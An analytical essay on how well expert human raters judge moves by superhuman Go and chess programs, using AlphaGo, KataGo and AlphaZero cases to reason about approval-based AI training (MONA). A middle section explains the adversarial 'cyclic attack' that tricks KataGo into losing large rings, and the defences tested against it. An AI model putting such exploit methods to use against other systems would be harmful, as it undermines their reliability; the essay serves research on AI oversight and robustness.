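A move can be good or bad, and experts who see it before the result can approve or reject it. Go and chess have supplied examples of all four combinations:

| | Experts approve | Experts reject |
|---|---|---|
| Good move | An odd exchange in one of AlphaGo's games against itself | Move 37, at first sight |
| Bad move | Deep Blue's stray rook move in 1997 | AlphaGo's play late in its fourth game against Lee Sedol |

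Move 37 (P10) is famous because AlphaGo went on to win the game. If AlphaGo had lost, people would probably remember the move as the beginner's mistake it first looked like, even though it would have been just as good.

Strong players recognize good moves all the time, but hardly anyone writes these verdicts down, and they rarely make news. For example, when Fan asked Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang about an exchange that AlphaGo had made unusually early in one of its games against itself, they told him it was unusual but lost nothing.

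Experts have rejected other good moves. In early 2017, a stronger version of AlphaGo played professionals online under the name Master. Redmond said in American Go E-Journal's *AGA Master Review Series* (2017) that in one of those games Master "plays the move that we thought to be bad" and makes it work. But Master won all 60 of its online games, so the move could have been slightly bad and still worked.

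### When the doubters were right

AlphaGo also won games despite making real mistakes. In the fifth game against Lee, its moves in the lower right between 48 and 58 lost useful possibilities and let Lee take the lead. Redmond suspected that it had missed a standard trick called the tombstone squeeze, which human players learn as a pattern. Hassabis agreed that the program had made a bad mistake early on. AlphaGo recovered and won, and few people outside Go remember the mistake.

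The fourth game, on 13 March 2016, is better known because AlphaGo lost it. Lee had taken territory along the edges while AlphaGo, playing Black, built a large area in the centre. With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between black ones at L11, and AlphaGo answered at K10. According to Hassabis, quoted in 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo*, this reply was the mistake, but AlphaGo's evaluation did not reflect it until around move 87. At move 79, AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning was still about 70%.

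AlphaGo had rated Lee's wedge as a very unlikely move for a human. As the forum user Uberdude pointed out in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, the program had therefore spent few of its simulations on positions after the wedge, so it had little to build on when Lee played it.

Once AlphaGo's estimate had dropped, it played a run of very bad moves between 87 and 101. SmartGo, the maker of another Go program, explains how a search like AlphaGo's can produce them. A losing program may make a threat that the opponent can easily answer. In some of the simulated games the opponent fails to answer, and the program wins. Those wins raise the threat's average above that of a quiet move. A real opponent answers, and the exchange leaves the program in a worse position. The value network could detect this, but the program has no rule for trusting it over the simulated games in such cases.

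A rater who gave these moves low scores would have been right. According to beSUCCESS, David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, told reporters that it was hard to predict where self-play would leave "holes in its knowledge". He added that DeepMind could not easily find such weaknesses with internal tests alone.

### Did move 78 work?

Experts praised Lee's wedge at first, the opposite of their reaction to move 37. Gu Li called it divine, and Redmond called it "really brilliant" in American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016). Garlock's *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa* (2016) reports that by the next day Redmond had gone through the variations and was convinced that the wedge did not work.

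Others doubted the wedge before praise for it became the consensus. On the American Go Association's broadcast, the professionals Myungwan Kim and Hajin Lee could not make it work against the right reply, according to a player in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (2016). That reply, L10, threatens the white stone from below, and a strong amateur can find it with some thought.

Analysis by later engines supports the doubters. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo still gives Black a comfortable lead after the wedge. Another open-source engine, Leela Zero, did not search L11 in about five million simulations. When it played against itself from the wedge, it first repeated AlphaGo's wrong reply, but Black still won. This was one informal trial, but it suggests that AlphaGo lost because of its later moves as well as move 79.

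Lee was behind and had no good alternative to move 78, at L11. The move was very effective against the AlphaGo he faced that day, but it would have achieved little against an opponent who found the reply at L10. The experts who praised it after the game were partly praising the result, much as they did with move 37.

### The ring that KataGo misjudged

In game 4 a great player found a weakness in AlphaGo by himself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to look for such weaknesses in KataGo. The program played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

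The first attack got KataGo to end the game too early, and a simple rule stopped it. In the second, known as the cyclic attack, the attacking program gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, surrounds the ring, and captures it by filling the last empty point next to it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

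The attack won 97% of games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, a setting at which KataGo is already stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it ran ten million simulations per move. Yet amateurs beat the attacking program, because it plays badly apart from this trick.

One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional virtually certain to beat anyone.

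KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attack soon stopped working, but further training against the improved KataGo produced new versions of it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

| KataGo or similar program | Simulations per move | Games won by a new cyclic attack |
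|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with newly found attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the attackers had different amounts of training and the programs different amounts of search. For the fifth row, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, nine times. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had met, but lost to new ones. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, won 81% of its games against it at 512 simulations, but only 4% at 4,096.

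The program in the last row was trained to test an explanation. KataGo's developer had suggested that KataGo's type of network learns a local method for deciding whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore used a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. Their program reached professional strength but had the same weakness. They now suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never need to learn about rings.

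The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so these figures do not show how KataGo's 2026 networks would do.

A human rater watching the ring close could have marked down KataGo's moves elsewhere on the board long before the result showed that they were mistakes. But such positions are rare in ordinary play. Thousands of people had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one had exploited the weakness.

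### Giving a machine too much credit

The usual example of a bad move that experts approved is Deep Blue's 1997 rook move, which Hsu blamed on a bug. Hsu helped build Deep Blue, so he is a good witness to what caused the move, but a weaker one to its effect on Kasparov's confidence. Kasparov's team did not exactly say that the move was good. They saw no purpose in it and assumed that the machine had found one.

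The second game may contain a similar case. Kasparov resigned, then learned the next day that Deep Blue had made a mistake near the end and that he could apparently have forced a draw by repeatedly checking the king. If so, he had trusted a bad move by the machine enough to give up a game he could have saved. Blay's *Some questions after move 37* disputes this because modern computer analysis rates the final position as winning for Deep Blue.

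These cases show that experts sometimes approve bad moves, but they don't show how often, because an expert who approves a bad move usually has no reason to look at it again.

### How often do professionals choose the engine's move?

Agreement rates are less selective than anecdotes. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打*, a July 2026 article in the Guangzhou newspaper Yangcheng Evening News, reports that the moves of the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, match AI suggestions 37.5% of the time. The average, presumably among professionals, is 28.5%. In a game where each side makes 110 moves, that is about 41 matches for Shin and 31 for an average player.

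The newspaper does not say which engine produced the figures, how long it searched, how many games the count included, or whether only the engine's first choice counted as a match. All of these affect the match rate. So do the positions themselves, since obvious captures and forced replies raise the rate, and a quiet opening with six equally good moves lowers it.

Shin's match rate of 37.5% does not mean that his other moves are mistakes. Even AlphaGo's most famous move, move 37 in the second game against Lee, would be a mismatch on a strict count, because KataGo would have played one exchange before it.

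The rate does set a rough minimum for the top-left cell. A player who picks the engine's move unprompted would presumably approve it when somebody else played it. He would also approve many moves he hadn't thought of.

The average loss per move is more informative, because it weighs each mistake by the points it loses. Shin's experience allows a rough estimate. According to the same report, he has never beaten the AI in practice with a two-stone handicap and has a chance only with three. In an even game White gets about 7 points for moving second, so the first move is worth about 7 points, and a whole extra move about 14. A player who places two stones before White starts is about 7 + 14 = 21 points ahead, if White gets no compensation. With three stones the lead is about 35.

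If Shin can't hold a 21-point lead against the engine but can sometimes hold a 35-point lead, the engine gains roughly 21 to 35 points on him over a game. That averages about 0.2 to 0.3 points per move over 110 moves.

This is only a rough figure. A player who is ahead gives up points on purpose to keep the game simple, and the engine loses some points too, so the figure measures the difference between the player and the engine. It also doesn't show how the losses are distributed. A hundred slips of a quarter of a point add up to the same loss as two blunders of 12 or 13 points. Chess analysts use a similar average, counted in hundredths of a pawn, and it has the same limitation.

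### Finding a move and judging it

Agreement rates and average losses both measure what people played. A rater has an easier job, at least in principle, because someone else has already found the move. Players often overlook a move but see its point as soon as it appears on the board. If most of an engine's advantage came from such moves, a human rater could approve nearly all of them.

Published commentary comes closer to measuring judgment, because the commentator grades moves already played. In *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo* (2022), the amateur player Knotwilg compared the verdicts in Lee's first book of annotated games with KataGo's. The first game is from a 2000 final, in which Lee played White against Yoo Changhyuk. Lee wrote the commentary long afterwards, with far more time than a player has at the board.

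| Move | Lee's verdict | KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| 26 and 28 (Lee) | Too passive | First choice both times |
| 29 (Yoo) | Wrong direction | First choice |
| 30 (Lee) | Not good in this position | First choice |
| 32 (Lee) | Slow but solid | Loses points |
| 67 and 69 (Yoo) | Should have applied more pressure | First choice both times |
| 109 (Yoo) | The losing move | Loses about 5.5 points |

Lee faulted seven moves. Six were KataGo's first choice, and KataGo rated the last as a disaster. Lee was right about that one, the biggest mistake, and he named the move that Yoo should have played instead, which would have put Yoo about two points ahead.

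The second game, a 2001 loss to Lee Changho, follows much the same pattern. Lee repeatedly blames his troubles on his own move 12, which lost 0.7 points by KataGo's estimate, but he calls move 20, which lost 2.2, a fair choice. He also describes Lee Changho's move 55 as a critical mistake in direction, although KataGo rates it as the best move available.

In several of these cases, the players found the engine's move during the game and Lee rejected it afterwards. Another player in the thread, jeromie, concluded that a strong player can talk himself out of a good move as easily as into one. Farquhar and colleagues expect judging a plan to be easier than coming up with one. That may still be right on the whole, but judging is evidently a separate skill, and more time doesn't automatically improve it.

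Two games checked by one amateur are a small sample, and Knotwilg chose which comments to discuss. Another user, kvasir, asked whether a ghostwriter had written Lee's book, but Knotwilg thought the comments were too personal for that. Lee also knew who had won, and Knotwilg suspected that the memory of losing affected his view of move 12.

The user CDavis7M also objects that moves 26 and 28 may suit an engine but not Lee. Taking territory early gives the opponent influence, which an engine can reduce later. If Lee was less able to do that, his criticism might have been correct for him. As with move 78, a rater has to know who will play the rest of the game.

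Experts can also use harsh words when the disagreement is trivial. *Reviewing Lee Sedol's commented games with KataGo*, by CDavis7M and kvasir, discusses an older move that an unnamed professional had called "incomprehensible". KataGo estimates that the move lowered the chance of winning by 0.2%. That difference is too small to count the move as a blunder or the professional's verdict as a serious error.

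Experts don't always reject the same moves, either. John Fairbairn, who compiles books from many professionals' commentaries on the same games, reports in the thread that one group sometimes calls a move brilliant while another calls it a bad mistake and a third doesn't mention it. The great player Go Seigen regretted one move right after the game but decided years later that it had been right. Averaging several raters would help with disagreements like these, but it wouldn't correct an error the raters share.

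### Can the engine serve as the judge?

All these comparisons treat KataGo's rating as the truth, which is reasonable for large differences but less safe for a difference of half a point. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on endgame puzzles that White can win by half a point and for which another program can calculate perfect play. On 22 difficult puzzles, a strong KataGo network with 100 simulations per move found a correct move 73.6% of the time. More search improved the results at first and then made them worse. In matches against the perfect program from an easier set of positions, KataGo kept the win 90.8% of the time.

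An engine can also miss a move that people have found. In 2019, no engine could solve a problem from a Japanese collection of 1713 that is often described as the hardest in Go, so an engine check would have marked the human solvers wrong. KataGo then trained for a week with about 70% of its games starting from that problem, according to the blog of Jane Street, the trading firm that published the early work on the program. KataGo rediscovered one of the strangest human moves in the accepted solution only in the last few days of that training.

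KataGo learned from the results of games it played from given positions, without any human opinion of the moves. It then suggested its own improvements, which turned a presumed three-point win for Black into a narrow win for White. Early human study seemed to support these improvements.

Constructed problems are much stranger than ordinary games, and KataGo would beat any of the problem's human solvers in a normal match. But such problems are a reason to ignore small differences. The 0.7-point difference in Lee's complaint about move 12 is close to the size where it's hard to say who is wrong.

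### Where does the engine gain its points?

The engine's advantage over a professional has two parts. Take a position where the engine's move is worth a few points more than the one the professional played. Show the professional both, without saying which is which. If he now picks the engine's move, he lost those points by failing to find it. If he still prefers his own, he lost them by misjudging it. Over a whole game:

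engine's advantage = points lost by not finding + points lost by misjudging

The number of good moves that experts reject matters less than how many points those moves are worth. Suppose an engine's 25-point advantage over a professional comes from 80 small slips by the professional worth 8 points together, three late blunders worth 12, and ten good engine moves that he would reject, worth 5. As a rater, he would be wrong about ten of the engine's moves in every game, but those moves would account for only a fifth of its advantage.

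Real games seem to look somewhat like this. In Lee's first annotated game, most of the moves he wrongly faulted came in the opening, when neither player's estimated lead exceeded about two and a half points. Yoo's move 109 lost the most points, and Lee knew the right answer to it. In the second game, kvasir found almost no errors in the opening, but nearly every move from 150 to 181 lost many points. Lee Changho won despite a final mistake that lost 12.1 points.

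Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, found a similar pattern in a large collection of professional games. In balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middlegame as unsettled fights accumulate, while engine error rates stay low. They used KataGo to evaluate positions, which may understate the errors of engines that resemble it. But professionals can often check a move in a late fight by reading out what follows, and many of these errors are probably miscalculations they would recognize once they saw the line.

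Most of the engine's advantage therefore probably comes from moves that experts would approve, and a smaller part from moves like P10. That part may have been larger in 2016, when professionals avoided whole types of move that engines often play, such as very early corner invasions. Even if rejecting such a move loses only half a point, the losses add up if a player has several chances a game to make the same mistake.

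We can't calculate the percentage split from any of these studies. Shin's handicap results measure only the total, and Lee's commentary includes verdicts on only a few moves. Measuring the parts would require professionals to judge unlabelled pairs of moves before seeing any result, and an engine to then estimate how much worse each wrong choice was.

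## Why do experts misjudge such moves, and can they learn not to?

A professional who prefers his own move to an engine's better one may have failed to foresee what follows, either because he didn't read far enough ahead or because he dismissed the engine's move out of habit. But he may also have correctly judged which move is better for a human player, or which gains more points, when the engine only needs to win. In those cases he may have predicted everything that follows, and a deeper understanding of Go wouldn't change his judgment.

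### The payoff comes too late to calculate

Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom the game designer Frank Lantz interviewed in August 2026, once studied a game that KataGo had played against itself. He thought one side had overlooked a trick about 50 moves ahead that would decide the game by two points. The person who had run the game checked the records and found that KataGo's analysis had included the trick. The losing side had played toward it because it was losing anyway and every other line was simpler for the opponent. Without those records, a rater would probably have scored the moves lower, taking them for an oversight.

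Morse doubts that the engine's main advantage is calculating further than people do. He thinks Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, was better than KataGo at reading out sequences in their July 2026 match. Shin could follow two very different lines to positions where he was winning by seven or nine points, but he couldn't tell which position was better. KataGo's network estimates such positions far more accurately. This is one teacher's view, but it fits move 37, which had no long forcing sequence behind it.

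A chess puzzle in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) shows how short the calculation can be. A grandmaster, playing White, moved a bishop to e3. AlphaZero would first move it to g5, let a black pawn chase it away by advancing to h6, and then retreat it to e3. The seemingly wasted move matters four moves later, when White makes the long-term queen sacrifice described earlier. That sacrifice leaves White better only because the pawn is on h6, and White would otherwise be lost.

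A grandmaster can easily calculate four moves, but judging the resulting position is hard when White has no queen and no forced win. More thinking time helps only if the expert can evaluate the positions he reaches, so it is better to show him the expected continuation and explain it. He could also consult an engine's estimate, but if the engine learned from wins and losses, his scores would again depend partly on game results.

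### A familiar pattern hides a better move

Experts rely on patterns when they can't calculate any further, but a pattern can also stop them from calculating. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, tested it by giving chess players positions with two solutions, a familiar one and a better but less familiar one.

One such problem could be solved by a familiar smothered mate, in which a knight checkmates a king boxed in by its own pieces, or by a quicker checkmate in three moves. After an average of 37 seconds, every player insisted that the smothered mate was the fastest, according to Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One*. The researchers then showed them a board on which only the three-move checkmate worked, and they found it without difficulty. One player said "No, it is impossible"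 on hearing that the same checkmate had been available in the earlier problem.

Bilalić and colleagues found that the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker. That is roughly 600 points on the usual chess rating scale, and a player with that advantage would normally score about 97% of the points. The effect was smaller for stronger experts.

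In a second study, *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked players' eye movements. Players who had found one solution said they were searching for a better one, but they kept looking at the parts of the board that mattered to the first. Extra time may therefore help little, because experts spend it on the idea they already have.

The familiar idea has this hold only when it is a good one. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) found that all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. When it was good but not the best, those who chose it kept looking at it throughout. P7, the move Redmond had expected in place of move 37, was perfectly good, so it would have given him no reason to look further.

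These experiments tested whether players could find a move, whereas a rater is shown the move. That would be enough for a three-move checkmate, because anyone can verify it. P10 offered no such proof, so a rater could see it and still reject it because players don't give up territory on the fourth line. The experiments suggest a remedy, although nobody in these studies tried it on raters. Players saw the alternative once the smothered mate was no longer possible, so a rater might do better if he first evaluated the position after the strange move, without the normal move for comparison.

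Asking more raters would help much less, because professionals learn many of the same proverbs and standard sequences, so habit probably leads them to make some of the same errors.

### The expert has a human player in mind

Go players call a group of stones weak when the opponent might still capture it. The owner can spend a move making it safe, or leave it and play somewhere more profitable. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that playing elsewhere gains 10 points if the group survives and costs 30 if it dies. If p is the player's chance of saving the group, then

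average gain = 10p − 30(1 − p)

A player who can save the group 75% of the time breaks even. An engine that saves it 98% of the time gains 9.2 points on average, and a human who saves it 70% of the time loses 2 points, so a professional who calls the move reckless would be giving another professional good advice.

This skill decided the first game of Shin's match against KataGo. After he slipped at move 90, his only chance was to capture White's stones in the centre, but the attack failed. Yangcheng Evening News noted that AI is at its best when keeping such groups alive.

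KataGo has a setting for handicap games that depends on the same idea. Morse explains that the developers trained it by having a copy of KataGo that ran many simulations per move play against a copy that ran few. The stronger copy learned aggressive moves that work because the weaker one can't find the refutation, but that might be poor against an equal opponent.

A rater can avoid this kind of error by getting to know the player who will finish the game, as Fan Hui did by playing against AlphaGo for five months. During training, however, the program keeps improving. Leaving a weak group undefended may be a mistake in its first week and correct a month later, so the rater would have to keep reassessing the program as well as its moves.

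### Points or wins

AlphaGo only had to win, so it would give up points in the endgame to make a win safer. This may explain move 167 in the second game against Lee. People who were counting territory called such moves slack.

Suppose AlphaGo can play a move that wins by about 10 points in 96 games out of 100, or one that wins by a point and a half in 99 out of 100. A program that aims to maximize its chance of winning, as AlphaGo does, should choose the second. A rater who counts points will prefer the first, even if they predicted both results perfectly.

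People count points because, as Morse says, they have no reliable way to estimate the chance of winning, and territory is the easiest thing to count. In a close game the two measures mostly agree. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, an essay by a competitive Go player, gives an example using komi, the points White receives for moving second. On an empty board, the player's engine gives White a 44% chance of winning with a komi of 6.5 and a 60% chance with 7.5, so one point adds 16 percentage points. For a player who is 20 points ahead near the end, one more point adds almost nothing.

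Raters who count points will therefore go wrong mainly in games that one side has nearly won, and telling them that only winning matters will fix this. An expert needs no extra skill at Go to recognize that a move that gives up points to protect a lead is safe, not slack. If the designer does care about the margin of victory, the rater's score was right and the AI's aim needs changing. KataGo, for example, considers points as well as the chance of winning, so when it is ahead it gives up fewer points than a program that aims only to win.

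### The early 3-3 invasion

Professionals have changed their minds about whole types of move. The best example is the early invasion at the 3-3 point, which is on the third line from both edges of a corner. The invader takes the corner as territory, usually where the opponent already has a stone one line further from each edge. In return, the opponent builds a wall of stones facing the rest of the board.

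Players had long disparaged the textbook version of this invasion in the opening, when the board is nearly empty and the opponent's wall has the most influence. AlphaGo did invade early, but Baker and Fan explain that it left out four stones of the standard sequence. This made the invader's corner slightly less secure but gave the opponent only moderate influence. The invader could also decide later whether to finish the sequence or escape along the side.

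By April 2017 the invasion had caused a stir among professionals, and at least one had tried it in an official game. The Korean professional Kim Jiseok had won a tournament game with another AlphaGo variation that most players would not have considered. Zhou Ruiyang said AlphaGo made players feel that "no move is impossible to play anymore". The early invasion has since become an ordinary opening move.

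The old verdict was partly right, since it applied to the invasion together with the sequence that normally followed. Partly out of habit, players wrongly assumed that this sequence would follow, but AlphaGo didn't play it. Morse thinks professionals learned from engines that any standard sequence can stop early if the rest of the board makes another move more urgent.

Experts learned the invasion after watching a program win. Nobody had persuaded them to play it beforehand, so the episode shows that experts can correct a shared error once they have seen results. We can't tell from it whether they would have corrected the error without seeing results.

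### Did professionals get better after 2016?

To measure learning across the whole profession, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from professional games between 1950 and 2021. They used only the first 60 moves of each game. For each position, KataGo chose its own move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The researchers then calculated

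decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move)

If KataGo's move gives a 52% chance of winning and the professional's gives 49%, the professional scores 97.

Decision quality changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Ordinary moves improved by about 0.60 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between players and move numbers. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in the database had played before. These new moves improved by about 1.1 points, almost twice as much as ordinary moves, so they went from scoring 0.61 points below ordinary moves to only about 0.09 below.

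Those gains are easier to picture as points on the board. *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* estimates that a one-point mistake early in the game lowers a player's win rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. At that rate, an improvement of 0.60 percentage points per move equals 0.03 to 0.06 of a point on the board, or one or two points over the 30 moves each player makes in this part of the game.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, compared 749,190 professional moves with an engine's choices and also found the clearest improvement early in the game. *Computers and chess masters*, a study of elite chess players that also summarises the research on Go, gives their estimate of the improvement as two percentage points within two years of a free engine's release in early 2017, with larger gains for younger players. The best evidence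 that the engines caused the improvement is a natural experiment in South Korea, also described in that study. Players doing military service without access to the engine didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether players had simply memorised the engines' moves. When they removed every move that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the total, the remaining moves still showed the improvement. So did replies to opponents who had departed from KataGo's choices. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, even though 99% of games had diverged from every earlier game by move 21.

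*Can superhuman AI help us improve?* argues that these tests rest on a misunderstanding of how Go players memorise. Players learn sequences for one corner at a time, and in the opening the corners hardly affect one another, so the whole board can be new even when every corner is familiar. In the paper's example, a practice game reached a position outside the online database at move 7, but through move 36 both players made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board. Engines also rate many opening moves as about equal, so an opponent who avoids KataGo's first choice may still play a familiar move.

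This objection seems right insofar as the tests can't rule out that players memorised corner sequences. The essay goes further and concludes that players haven't improved in the part of the game that matters. It bases this on a 2021 study that used a similar measure and found improvement only up to move 60, which is why the later study stopped there.

That result may not mean stagnation, for two reasons. First, once one side has a 90% chance of winning, a mistake of several points may hardly change the win rate, so learning to avoid such mistakes would hardly change the measure either. The essay describes this flaw but doesn't apply it to its own conclusion. Second, the positions may have become harder, in which case players who make as many errors as before have improved. Cerioli and colleagues measured how strongly the fates of different groups and contested areas depended on one another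 in games from 1980 to 2026. This entanglement began to rise around 2008, before AlphaGo, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high.

*Matilda* (2026) gives the sceptics some support. It tested how much an engine's search adds to a program that predicts which move a human will play. Search improved the predictions by about 1.8% for professionals of 2014–15 and 2.2% for those of 2025, and the gap between the two figures is well within the margin of error. If professionals had learned to judge positions as engines do, one might expect search to help clearly more in predicting the 2025 moves. But the program's model of human habits may already include what players learned from engines, and the test did not measure the quality of the moves.

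None of these studies asked professionals to judge a strange move. A player who would have rejected the early 3-3 invasion in 2015 will approve it now, but he may still be no better at judging the next strange move. If everyone studies with the same engine, new shared errors may also replace the old ones. For example, a panel of professionals who had learned to judge groups from KataGo might misjudge groups that form a ring, as KataGo does.

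### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero's puzzles

Schut and colleagues tried to teach experts concepts more general than particular moves. They compared the best line in AlphaZero's search with worse lines from the same position, and treated any pattern of activity in its network that was consistently stronger along the best line as a possible concept. To test whether a concept was useful, they checked whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples, and discarded the 97.6% that failed. They also discarded concepts that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's games could.

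One surviving concept involves moving pieces across the whole board. In one example, White's queen and rooks are aimed at a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on three or four concepts each. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

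| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two.

The total is encouraging, but luck could easily explain any one grandmaster's gain except the first's. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group took both tests without studying in between. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for odd moves. A rater who came to expect odd moves to be good would approve more of the good ones, but also more of the bad ones.

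The grandmasters' comments are closer to what a rater does. After seeing AlphaZero's continuations, they called the ideas "clever" and in one case a "very nice idea which is hard to spot". They could apparently see the point of moves they had failed to find. But they knew the solutions came from AlphaZero, and the researchers didn't mix in bad moves with equally impressive continuations, so the comments don't show whether the grandmasters could tell good moves from bad ones.

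### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He placed two stones before KataGo's first move, an advantage worth about 18.5 points. He had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and couldn't think during his turns. Few people in the Go world expected him to win the match, according to *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) on the news site 观察者网.

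Shin lost the first game, in which KataGo approached a corner from an unusual distance on the third move. He told reporters that the move took him completely by surprise and made his preparation worthless, and that he had felt like asking to start again.

According to Morse, Shin took the move as a sign that KataGo was choosing moves to exploit him, so he played too defensively and later had to overcompensate. Morse first thought the organisers had switched on the handicap setting, because KataGo almost never plays such a move without it. Shin didn't call the move bad, though it may well have been slightly worse than a normal one. If so, it worked because of what Shin believed about his opponent, and a rater judging the move alone would have missed most of its effect.

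Shin changed his approach for the second game. He chose the flying knife, a long and complicated corner sequence, to fill as much of the board as possible before KataGo could catch up, as Yangcheng Evening News reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Morse says Shin had memorised KataGo's own answers to it. KataGo fought back in the middlegame, and Shin said he thought for a while that he was losing, but he won by 4.5 points. He then won the third game by 11.5 points, as the Korean journalist 권 reported in *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (2026).

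KataGo thus gained about 14 points on him in the second game and seven in the third, much less than his record in practice games would suggest. But the match lasted only three games, and the short thinking time and missing handicap setting probably weakened KataGo.

Like Shin's practice games, the match measures only the total difference between the players, including any points he gave up on purpose. Morse thinks Shin deliberately gave up most of the points he lost in the third game. Shin repeatedly accepted a slightly worse result to make the position simpler. An engine would count these choices as small errors, but they were probably good decisions for a human with a large lead.

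The wins do show that Shin knew where his judgment was unreliable. He won by limiting open space and fights, which left him fewer difficult positions to judge. A rater who knew where his own judgment was unreliable could say which of his scores not to trust.

Experience with engines can also make players too trusting. Yangcheng Evening News observes that when an AI starts a fight or ignores a weak group, its human opponent will almost always assume that it has an answer ready. That is usually sensible during a game, but a rater who relied on it would be approving a move because of who played it. Shin doesn't always defer to the engine. Morse says that Shin, in commentaries on his own championship games, sometimes gives KataGo's recommendation, calls it one of the engine's errors and argues for a different move.

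## What does a misjudged move do to a program trained on approval?

A professional who wrongly criticizes an engine's move in a commentary has little effect on anything. But if his scores train a program, the program will play the move he prefers. How much weaker this makes it depends on how often such positions arise and how much worse his move is than the engine's in each one.

Farquhar and colleagues write ordinary training and MONA as two quantities to maximize. In each position, ordinary training favours the move with the highest

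reward now + expected sum of all later rewards

whereas MONA favours the move with the highest

reward now + approval

In Go and chess the reward is zero until the game ends. A program trained with MONA would therefore play whichever move the rater scores highest.

To say when a score is wrong, we need the true value of a move. Let Q(s, a) be the value of playing move a in position s. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, Q is the chance of winning. As in the game with seven counters, this value depends on who plays the rest of the game, so there is one Q for perfect play, another for an expert, and a different one for the program at each stage of its training.

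### What an accurate rater can teach

Suppose first that the approval for a move equals the expected value of the next position under perfect play. Then

reward now + approval = Q(s, a) under perfect play

The move with the highest Q under perfect play is by definition a best move, so a program that always picks it plays perfectly. This is Theorem C.3 in the MONA paper. Farquhar and colleagues call it an "existence proof" because nobody could supply such scores for a game like Go. But it does show that short-sighted training doesn't weaken a program by itself, so any loss of strength has to come from the scores.

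Theorem C.4 assumes a more realistic rater, an expert whose approval equals the true value of the next position if the expert took over from there. The program then picks the move with the highest Q under the expert's play. The theorem states that this program does at least as well as the expert, and the proof replaces the expert's moves one at a time:

1. Let the program make the first move and the expert all the others. The expected result is at least as good as if the expert had made every move, because the program chose the move that works best when the expert plays on.
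2. Let the program make the second move too. Whatever position it faces, its choice is again at least as good as the expert's, so the expected result cannot get worse.
3. Continue until the program makes every move.

The program can end up much stronger than its rater. Take a rater who plays the counter game by tossing a coin but knows exactly how often coin-tossing wins from each position. These are the scores he would give:

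| Counters in the pile | Score for taking one | Score for taking two |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 59% | 44% |
| 5 | 38% | 75% |
| 4 | 75% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% |

A program that always takes the higher-scoring option leaves six counters, then three, then none, so it has learned the rule of three from a rater who doesn't follow it. Moving first against an opponent who chooses moves by coin toss, as the rater does, the rater wins about 52% of games and the program wins all of them.

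This rater is odd, but Lindner describes something similar in Filan's interview. Lindner often recognises a student's research proposal as a great idea that he would not have had himself.

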